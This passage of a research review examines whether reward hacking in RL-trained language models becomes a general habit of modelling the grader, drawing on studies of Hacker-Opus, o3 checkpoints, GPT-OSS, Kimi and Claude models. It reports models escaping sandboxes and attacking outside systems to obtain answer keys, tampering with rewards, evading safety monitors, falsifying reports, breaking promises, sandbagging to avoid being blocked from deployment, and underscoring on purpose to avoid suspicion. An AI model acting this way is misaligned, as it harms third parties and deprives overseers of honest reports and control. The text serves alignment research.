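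Neither model became broadly misaligned. Partway through training, the researchers tried to encourage wider misbehaviour by adding forceful instructions never to exploit the grader, because they thought a model that learned to disobey these might start to disobey others. The reward dropped briefly and then recovered, and the researchers found no mention of the instructions in the transcripts they read. Results on tests for other kinds of misbehaviour barely changed.

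### Hacker-Opus

In August 2026, Anthropic described Hacker-Opus, a model that went much further to raise its score. It is about the size of the company's Opus models and was trained with large-scale reinforcement learning on 80 production environments that Anthropic knew were exploitable. The company considers this a plausible stand-in for a real training run without its usual work to prevent and detect exploits.

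In simulated security exercises, Hacker-Opus broke out of its permitted environment and attacked other systems to obtain an answer key. Some of the targets belonged to outside organisations, and in one exercise the model attacked such a system even after describing it as real. In another, it carried out an attack after reading notes from an earlier agent that had considered one and stopped for ethical reasons. It was also willing to tamper with its reward function, give dangerous advice to satisfy a grader, and evade safety monitoring to cheat.

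The checkpoint Anthropic started this training from never carried out an unauthorised attack in the same exercises, so training in exploitable environments is a plausible cause. However, the comparison can't separate the effect of rewarding exploits from the effect of a long period of reinforcement learning. A model given the same amount of training in repaired environments would be a better control.

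Hacker-Opus appeared aligned when there was no clear grader, or when misbehaving would not earn a high reward. The researchers found no evidence that it tried to preserve itself, sabotage research or gain reward beyond the current task. When it did misbehave, its written reasoning expressed a strong desire to satisfy the grader or score well. Because it behaved normally elsewhere, the problem was hard to detect with ordinary alignment tests.

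These results look more like grader-modelling than those of Yudelson and Ivanov do. A long attack to obtain an answer key takes more than a single memorised trick, and dangerous advice has little in common with an exploit for a coding test except that both might raise a score. The contrast between tasks with and without a grader is weaker evidence, because separate exploits triggered by signs of testing would also stay inactive in ordinary conversation. Changing what the model believes its grader rewards would be more informative. The model could also have a general tendency to pursue scores, drawing on many separate skills, including some it had before this training.

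| | GPT-OSS 120B and Kimi K2.5 | Hacker-Opus |
|---|---|---|
| Training environments | Adapted and custom-built, nearly all for software engineering | 80 production environments |
| New tasks with a grader | More exploits than before training, but often only one attempt | Long sequences of harmful actions to raise the score |
| Tasks without an evident grader | Almost no misbehaviour | Appeared aligned |

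The two studies agree about tasks without a grader. They differ mainly in how persistently the models pursued a score when one was available.

### Possible reasons for the difference

The simplest explanation for why one model uses a few familiar tricks and another carries out a long attack is that the second is more capable, even though both could have the same inclination to exploit. The GPT-OSS and Kimi models often misread what would earn reward or missed a file containing that information, and a more capable model would make fewer such mistakes. Size alone is a poor predictor of how much a model exploits, though. In EleutherAI's tests, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model exploited far less without prompting than the 20-billion-parameter GPT-OSS model.

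The number and variety of exploits might also matter, but researchers have proposed nearly opposite effects. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom trained four open models at the UK AI Security Institute on programming-contest problems with three easily memorised exploits. They suggest that memorising each exploit is the simplest solution when there are few, but that a general reward-seeking circuit is simplest when there are many. The calculation of the crossover between separate exploits and a grader model uses the same reasoning.

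Yudelson and Ivanov suggest that more diverse exploits may instead favour a toolkit of separate strategies. A model trained on a few exploits might come to represent itself as a reward hacker, while a model trained on many might learn a strategy for each kind of task without representing itself that way. They offer this to explain why their models did not develop emergent misalignment. The two proposals don't directly contradict each other, because a model could have a general mechanism for inferring what graders check without representing itself as a reward hacker.

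Yudelson and Ivanov say their suggestion is somewhat post hoc and hard to distinguish from the possibility that they didn't train hard enough. They also doubt that their environments were more diverse than those in earlier Anthropic experiments that did produce emergent misalignment. Hacker-Opus also poses a difficulty for the suggestion, because it trained in 80 environments and pursued scores more generally than their models did. But those environments might share a few grader designs, which would make them less varied than their number implies. To test either proposal, researchers would have to vary the number of exploits while keeping the model and the amount of training fixed.

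The kind of environment may matter as much as the number. Nearly all of Yudelson and Ivanov's environments were for software engineering, and their models exploited such tasks much more often than others. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) studied models that looked for loopholes in systems of rules. Models trained on historical regulations also found loopholes in synthetic and fictional rule systems they had not seen. The share of loopholes found by the best checkpoint was more than 15 percentage points higher than the share found by models trained directly on those systems.

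The paper attributes this to the fact that real regulations contain several interacting loopholes, so a model has to keep adapting after one is closed. The result comes from the best checkpoint, so it looks stronger than a typical one would. It still supports the argument that repeatedly closing loopholes favours a general ability over fixed exploits. Anthropic's production environments may have had more of these interacting loopholes than tasks with a deliberately planted flaw.

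Too little training is another possible explanation. Yudelson and Ivanov acknowledge that their reinforcement learning may have been underpowered, especially for Kimi, which started with a lower tendency to exploit and was harder to train. But more training would not necessarily have produced a mechanism that models the grader. They estimate that the universal exploit might have become dominant instead. That exploit worked on every synthetic task, so a model that relied on it would have gained little on those tasks from understanding the individual tests.

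### Prior knowledge and exploration

The models also started with different amounts of information about graders and exploits.

| Experiment | What the researchers supplied |
|---|---|
| EleutherAI, fine-tuning | 371 examples of 13 exploit types, and hints in every problem |
| Marks and colleagues | Invented documents about 52 reward-model errors |
| Golechha and colleagues, with prompts | Descriptions of three exploits, with a request not to use them |
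| Golechha and colleagues, with documents | About 70,000 invented documents about the same three exploits |
| Yudelson and Ivanov | No description of the exploits |

Golechha and colleagues found that models can know about an exploit without being inclined to use it. When the prompt described the exploits, all four models learned to use them under most training settings. When the models had read about the exploits only in training documents, both Olmo models learned to use them but neither GPT-OSS model did. After training on the documents, models mentioned the specific exploits in 25 to 30 per cent of answers to general questions about reward hacking, up from 0 to 7 per cent, but they still seldom used the exploits on coding problems without some encouragement.

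Yudelson and Ivanov got GPT-OSS 120B to exploit without any such documents, so special instruction isn't necessary. They suggest that the documents could still lead a model to treat reward hacking as a single trait, when it might otherwise learn each exploit as a separate skill. But they also note that Anthropic and the UK group both saw some emergent misalignment in models given information about exploits only in their prompts, which is evidence against this suggestion.

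Several groups helped their models discover exploits. Yudelson and Ivanov used a curriculum to encourage exploration and changed the mix of environments as the models mastered some of them. Golechha and colleagues increased the number of attempts per problem for models that had learned about exploits from documents. The initial examples in Marks and colleagues' experiment were not essential, but they made sure the model tried the exploits during reinforcement learning. This agrees with the toy model in *Physics of RL*, where training cannot strengthen a behaviour that never occurs.

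Exploiting also became more consistent, particularly in the more capable models, when Golechha and colleagues used harder tasks. They chose contest problems on which Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored only about 5 per cent. Honest attempts earned very little reward on these problems, so they competed only weakly with exploiting.

In Golechha and colleagues' experiments, the KL penalty seemed to affect whether models wrote about the exploits they used. Some models trained with the penalty wrote reasoning about an honest solution and then used an exploit anyway, while models trained without it more often reasoned about the exploit. The researchers suspect that exploiting without mentioning it reflects more memorisation. That would fit the earlier calculation, in which the penalty discourages written reasoning about graders if the reference model rarely produced any. But a model could also reason about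 the grader without writing it down, and the finding rests on only a few comparisons.

### Why transfer doesn't show that exploits merged

When a trained model exploits a grader it has never encountered, training may have replaced its old exploits with one mechanism that models graders. Three other explanations don't involve such a replacement. Training may have taught the model a trick that happens to work again, or made it more willing to use an ability it already had, as seems to have happened with GPT-OSS in EleutherAI's experiment. Or the model may have followed information about graders from the start, as in the experiment with invented documents.

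A shared willingness to cheat would be especially easy to mistake for a grader-modelling mechanism. One circuit might determine whether the model looks for an exploit, while separate circuits carry out the early exit, the copied answer and the flattery. Disabling the first circuit would stop all three exploits even though they had never merged. Researchers would therefore also need to find what selects the exploit for each grader. If the shared circuit only turns cheating on or off, altering it should change how often the model cheats but not which exploit it uses.

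The order of events matters too, but most of these studies measure a model only before and after training. The few measurements taken during training don't show a late switch. In Marks and colleagues' experiment, exploitation of both the held-out errors and new errors in the prompt rose over the second stage. Yudelson and Ivanov found that exploitation in the environment with limited processors increased steadily while the model trained on other tasks. A gradual change in behaviour could still hide a change of mechanism, as accuracy did for thousands of epochs in modular addition.

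Golechha and colleagues saw one pattern that resembles a late change. In several long runs, the model learned to exploit, its reward collapsed almost to zero, and then it learned to exploit again more reliably. They have no explanation and think it may be only a fault in the training process. A commenter compared it to grokking and suggested checking whether the second rise involved different internal representations from the first. The resemblance is limited, because a network that groks keeps answering its training questions correctly, whereas these models lost their exploits before learning them again.

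## What developers have measured during the training of frontier models

Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, throughout training. Researchers can test these checkpoints in sequence to see whether the model's focus on graders increases as reinforcement learning continues.

### Two copies with opposite beliefs

Højmark and colleagues measured whether a model does what it thinks its grader rewards when somebody else wants the opposite. Some of their tests used a harmless choice of programming style. A user might ask for a Python function that picks out the names beginning with A from a list. The model can write a for-loop, which adds the names to an empty list one at a time, or a list comprehension, which builds the whole list in a single expression. Both give the same result, so the task gives little reason to prefer either.

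The researchers made two copies of a model and trained each on about 9,200 invented documents, such as training manuals, meeting transcripts and company style guides. For one copy, the documents described an OpenAI grader that gives higher scores to list comprehensions, and a community of users who prefer for-loops. The other copy's documents described the reverse. Both copies then did the same programming tasks, with prompts that didn't mention these preferences.

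The percentages in this example are invented. They show how often each copy would write a list comprehension.

| | First copy | Second copy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The grader prefers | List comprehensions | For-loops | |
| Users prefer | For-loops | List comprehensions | |
| A model that follows the grader | 90% | 30% | +60 points |
| A model that follows users | 30% | 90% | −60 points |
| A model that follows neither | 60% | 60% | 0 |

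The documents described only preferences and never an AI model acting on them, so the copies had no behaviour to imitate.

A gap in percentage points can hide a large effect when a model already uses one style almost every time. For their averages, the researchers therefore used log-odds:

$$\Delta = \ln\frac{R_1}{1-R_1} - \ln\frac{R_2}{1-R_2}$$

R₁ and R₂ are the two copies' rates. Rates of 90 and 30 per cent give a Δ of about 3.0. Rates of 99 and 90 per cent differ by only nine points but give a Δ of about 2.4.

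Højmark and colleagues repeated the procedure with two other style choices: the type of quotation mark and the way the code handles errors. They also set the grader against OpenAI's leadership and against an invented EU law, which they expected to matter least.

To check the method, they trained three versions of GPT-OSS 120B, one to please users, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified whom each version was trained to please. On three other tests, the version trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader. The original model had also leaned that way, and this version had learned its preference least well of the three. The method therefore seems more dependable on simple tasks than on others.

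### Checkpoints from the o3 run

The researchers then tested four checkpoints, all from before any safety training, from a reinforcement learning run that OpenAI used to improve o3's capabilities. They trained 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for each combination of the three styles, six pairs of authorities and two directions, then gave the copies 14 coding evaluations. Ten of these evaluations included an ethical conflict, such as whether to falsify a compliance report, but the researchers looked only at the style of the code.

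Averaged over the 14 evaluations, the gap in the grader's favour trended upward from the early to the late checkpoints, whichever authority opposed the grader. The gaps between the other authorities changed comparatively little. The table gives the estimated probability that the gap in the grader's favour grew between the two checkpoints, for four of the evaluations and for the average. A probability of 0.5 would mean that an increase and a decrease were equally likely.

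| Evaluation | Grader against users | Grader against OpenAI's leadership | Grader against EU law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short Python tasks | >0.999 | >0.999 | >0.999 |
| Coding with a promise to a supervisor | >0.999 | 0.994 | >0.999 |
| Coding with an ethical dilemma | 0.17 | 0.89 | >0.999 |
| Longer programming exercises | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.60 |
| Average of all 14 | >0.999 | >0.999 | >0.999 |

These probabilities overstate the certainty because they allow only for chance variation in a given copy's answers, and each rate came from a single trained copy. When the researchers repeated one setting five times on a smaller model, with partly different documents, the results varied by 4 to 6 percentage points. All the checkpoints also came from one training run.

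Højmark and colleagues don't know why the increase was weaker on some evaluations. Those tasks may prompt less reward-seeking, or the model may have recalled the documents less often during them. The researchers limit their claims to the kinds of task they tested because they expect reward-seeking to depend on context. The uneven increase could mean that the model follows graders through several partly separate routines, but uneven recall would produce the same pattern.

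### A promise that depends on the grader

Højmark and colleagues used the same method to test honesty. In one task, an agent needs a file-editing tool to finish a programming job. Its supervisor will grant the necessary access only if the agent promises never to use the tool, so the agent can't finish the job without breaking its promise.

One copy of each checkpoint read documents about a grader that rewards finishing tasks by any means and OpenAI leaders who demand honesty. The other copy read documents with the two preferences swapped.

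| Checkpoint | Breaks the promise when it believes the grader rewards finishing | Breaks the promise when it believes the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint broke its promise at close to the 87 per cent rate even before reading any documents, so it may have been behaving all along as if finishing was what counted. The early checkpoint broke its promise less often after reading either set of documents, and the researchers suspect this was because both sets drew attention to honesty.

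In one transcript, the late checkpoint recalled that OpenAI's leadership treated any broken commitment as a serious failure, then reasoned that graders usually check whether the tests pass. It made the promise and broke it without telling the user. The researchers chose this transcript as a clear example, so it doesn't show how common such reasoning was. But in a second task, where the model could avoid penalties by falsifying regulatory reports, the gap between the two copies was also much larger at the late checkpoint.

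Environment-specific exploits would not produce this result, because both copies faced the same environment and cues. At the late checkpoint, some mechanism in the model linked its belief about the grader to its decision to keep or break a promise. The experiment doesn't establish whether the same mechanism also controlled the style of the model's code.

### Other explanations for the trend

A larger gap could mean that the grader comes up more often in the model's reasoning, or that it has more influence on the model's decision when it does. Later checkpoints mentioned the documents' contents more often in their written reasoning. Among the 20 per cent of attempts at the ten ethical coding tasks with the longest reasoning, the rate rose from about 1 per cent at the early checkpoint to 11 per cent at the late one. These mentions were almost always of the grader's preference. Every checkpoint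 correctly described the documents' contents when the researchers asked directly.

To distinguish the two possibilities, the researchers looked only at attempts in which the model had recalled an authority's preference correctly. The average gap still grew against each of the three opponents, with an estimated probability of at least 0.997. But these attempts made up at most 1.1 per cent of the early checkpoint's attempts on each of the ten ethical coding tasks, so they may be unusual in other ways. The better-supported part of the explanation is that the model thought about the grader more often. In the toy model from *Physics of RL*, this would be a rise in the propensity for reward-seeking.

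Graders may also be more closely associated with programming than users or company leaders are, so more training on code could make a model's reasoning turn to them first. Højmark and colleagues suggest testing this by setting the grader against Python's official style guide, but have not done so. They consider this explanation less likely because the trend also appeared in the ethical coding tasks.

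A version of the method that states the preferences in the prompt did not reproduce the trend. Depending on where in the prompt the preferences appeared, the early checkpoint's gaps were often at least as large as the late checkpoint's. The researchers think that more capable models recognise such a prompt as a test and try to work out what the tester wants. For GPT-5.5, a later OpenAI model, adding one line that encouraged it to think about the purpose of the task changed two gaps from 19 and 40 points to slightly negative values.

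This explanation is plausible, but the researchers expected the late checkpoint to be more reward-seeking, and they put more trust in the method whose results matched that expectation. They acknowledge that the results from prompts do little to rule out the opposite reading. They also had to revise their documents and training procedure many times before the main method worked reliably.

### Models that had learned to exploit

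Højmark and colleagues also applied the method to the GPT-OSS and Kimi models that Yudelson and Ivanov later interpreted as having learned a set of tricks. The table shows the gap in the grader's favour for list comprehensions and for-loops on short Python tasks.

| Model | Original | After training in exploitable environments |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B, average over three opposing authorities | 33 points | 86 points |
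| GPT-OSS 120B, against users | 29 points | 83 points |
| Kimi K2.5, average over three opposing authorities | 2 points | 15 points |
| Kimi K2.5, against users | 0 points | 7 points |

Kimi's smaller change fits the impression of researchers at Redwood Research that GPT-OSS had developed a stronger tendency to exploit. Kimi might also be less influenced by a grader that the documents attributed to OpenAI, since a different company made Kimi.

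The documents never mentioned the exploits from training. Højmark and colleagues infer that the models had acquired a broad tendency to satisfy the grader instead of a few narrow tricks. This inference and the toolkit interpretation may both be right, because they rest on experiments that measured different things. In Yudelson and Ivanov's new environments, a model had to discover what earned reward and then find a way to get it. In the test with documents, the model already knew the grader's preference, and satisfying it took no special skill. GPT-OSS could therefore be strongly inclined to please graders and still depend on a handful of familiar tricks to exploit them.

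Some evidence suggests that narrower habits remained. Højmark and colleagues gave the models coding problems with one impossible test, which contradicted another test. After reading the documents, the trained GPT-OSS model edited the test file in only 2 per cent of attempts, no more often than the original model. But it got the impossible test to pass in 39 per cent of attempts, against 16 per cent for the original, by writing a special case into its solution. The trained Kimi model still edited the test file in 13 per cent of attempts, against none for the original.

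The researchers also asked one copy of the trained GPT-OSS model, in an ordinary chat, what its documents had described. In 23 of 96 samples it gave no usable answer, typically because it tried to consult a code repository, the web or another unavailable source. The researchers attribute this to its training, which had taught it to search for information about graders. A model that understood its situation would have just answered, so this looks more like a misplaced habit.

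A more direct test of the toolkit interpretation would use the same kind of documents in an exploitable environment. One copy of the model could learn from them that the grader reads only an exit code, and the other that it compares the output with a stored answer. If the model chooses its exploits by modelling the grader, the copies should try different ones. If both tried the same exploit first, a tendency to try to please the grader would not determine which exploits the model chooses.

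### What models write about their graders

Developers can also count how often a model mentions graders in its written reasoning. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) did this for the o3 run in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, a post on OpenAI's alignment blog. They define "metagaming" as reasoning about feedback or oversight that lies outside the story of the task, such as wondering whether hidden tests will run after the model submits its code.

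Metagaming increased over the run, both on alignment tests and on difficult engineering tasks. A narrower kind, in which the model wrote that it was in an alignment test, rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent on the alignment tests, although the run did not include training on alignment environments. The model did not become significantly better at telling real conversations from tests when asked to, so the researchers suggest that it had become more inclined to think about testing but no more able to recognise it. GPT-OSS changed in a similar way in EleutherAI's fine-tuning experiment.

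In the task about falsifying reports, the share of attempts with metagaming rose steadily while the length of the reasoning stayed about the same, so longer reasoning doesn't explain the increase. In five of the alignment environments, the model also increasingly used "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" for whoever or whatever might be judging it. The use of the same unusual terms in different environments could reflect a shared concept of a judge, though the model could also produce the same words through different circuits.

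Metagaming also depended on the consequences of the score. In one version of a test, a high score on a set of questions would block the model's deployment, which gave it a reason to do badly on purpose. Reasoning about being evaluated increased over training in this version, but not in the version where a low score would block deployment.

The increase in metagaming is weak evidence that exploits had merged because, according to Schoen and Nitishinskaya, the observed rate of successful reward hacking across all training environments stayed very low during this part of the run. The researchers could have missed exploits, and others might have formed earlier. But the simpler interpretation is that the model became more attentive to graders without first learning many separate exploits. Similarly, in Raventós and colleagues' regression experiment, networks with enough varied tasks moved towards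 the general solution throughout training.

The forum post *a toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward* describes a model that reasoned explicitly about reward before its alignment training began. It concludes that models with the abilities of late 2024 could discover strategies for gaming their training more easily than its author had expected. Such reasoning would be the starting point for a general mechanism that models the grader.

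Later training changed metagaming in o3 by very different amounts. The table compares the last checkpoint of the capabilities run with the model OpenAI deployed.

| Test | Metagaming, last checkpoint | Metagaming, deployed o3 | Misaligned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| A programming task with no solution | 62.1% | 58.3% | |
| Falsifying regulatory reports | 54.9% | 2.7% | Fell from 95.2% to 0.7% |
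| Doing badly on purpose to avoid being blocked | 23.5% | 54.5% | Rose from 1.7% to 10.8% |

If one mechanism produced all this reasoning, weakening it should have reduced metagaming in every test. Training may instead have changed several routines separately, or changed the cues that activate a single mechanism. The model may also have stopped writing about oversight in the second test while still taking it into account. Schoen and Nitishinskaya were investigating this last possibility.

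Counts of written reasoning don't always agree. On tests designed to provoke reward-seeking, Højmark and colleagues found that the early and late o3 checkpoints stated an intention to satisfy a grader at about the same rate, in 30 to 32 per cent of transcripts. The checkpoints took actions aimed at the grader more often, in 39 to 42 per cent of transcripts, so they sometimes did this without mentioning the grader. The late checkpoint did search for grading scripts more often than the early one.

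Anthropic's models, like OpenAI's, have written about graders. According to Højmark and colleagues, early training snapshots of Claude Opus 4.8 speculated about what a grader would probably check and adjusted their answers to suit. In one case, Claude Mythos Preview gained unauthorised access to the correct answers, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". That plan required Mythos Preview to model whoever might review the score, but one case can't show how it came to reason this way.

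### Grader awareness in the activations

Researchers can look for unwritten thoughts about graders in a model's activations. One tool is a linear probe, a weighted sum of activations that researchers fit to tell two kinds of input apart. If v is the list of weights and h the list of activations, the probe's score is

$$s = v \cdot h + b$$

where b is a constant. A high score might indicate, for example, that the model is representing a grader.

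Højmark and colleagues report that Anthropic automatically monitored Claude Opus 4.8's activations during training and found signs of grader awareness in around 5 per cent of sampled episodes, even where the prompt did not mention grading and the model wrote nothing about it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are versions of a later model with the same weights but different safeguards. It reports that grader awareness in this model varied between groups of coding environments, increased during training and was lower in deployment.

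According to a summary by Højmark and colleagues, the linear probes for Fable 5 found different internal representations in environments that were easier to exploit and those that were harder. Both this difference and the model's unwritten reasoning about graders grew over training. The model may have learned to estimate whether a grader is exploitable, which a grader-modelling mechanism would need to do. But a model with separate exploits would also benefit from recognising where they work, and a probe could separate the environments using any feature that tends to accompany a weak grader.

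Probes can detect information that the model doesn't use, so Anthropic also used steering, in which researchers change the activations directly, for instance by subtracting a multiple of v from h. Steering against the representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its training reward. In coding environments, it changed how the model communicated, among other things.

The fall in reward is better evidence than the probes alone, because it suggests that the model used the representation to score well. It doesn't show that the model used it to exploit anything, because honest programmers also think about what tests will check, and a grader that reads explanations may reward clear ones. Steering can also disrupt unrelated abilities, so the result would be stronger evidence if an equally large change in an unrelated direction did not lower the reward.

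The lower rate of grader awareness in deployment matches what Schoen and Nitishinskaya found in written reasoning. They confirmed metagaming in about 0.01 per cent of a sample of internal conversations with OpenAI's coding tool and about 0.03 per cent of a sample of ChatGPT's replies. As with Hacker-Opus, the lower rate in deployment is consistent with both a model of the grader and separate exploits that respond to signs of testing.

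### Exploits that could persist beside a model of the grader

If exploits had merged into one mechanism, attention to graders would probably increase. But it could also increase while every old exploit stayed in place. A model might use a stored exploit when it recognises a test program, and reason about the grader only when the task is unfamiliar. Its average attention to graders would then rise as training introduced new environments.

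None of the developers' measurements shows how many circuits produce the exploits. The tests with invented documents measure how strongly a belief affects behaviour, but several circuits could respond to the same belief. A linear probe can find an activation direction common to many environments, but different circuits could use that direction to produce different exploits. Even the steering result could come from a shared switch that activates separate exploits.

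Steering could provide a closer test if researchers applied it to a series of checkpoints, as Nanda and colleagues did with their deletions. They would first need a model that had learned several exploits separately. Steering against the representation of the grader should leave those exploits working early in training and disable them all once they had merged. Researchers would also have to check that the old triggers no longer produced the exploits without the shared representation, because a model could keep the separate triggers alongside the merged mechanism.
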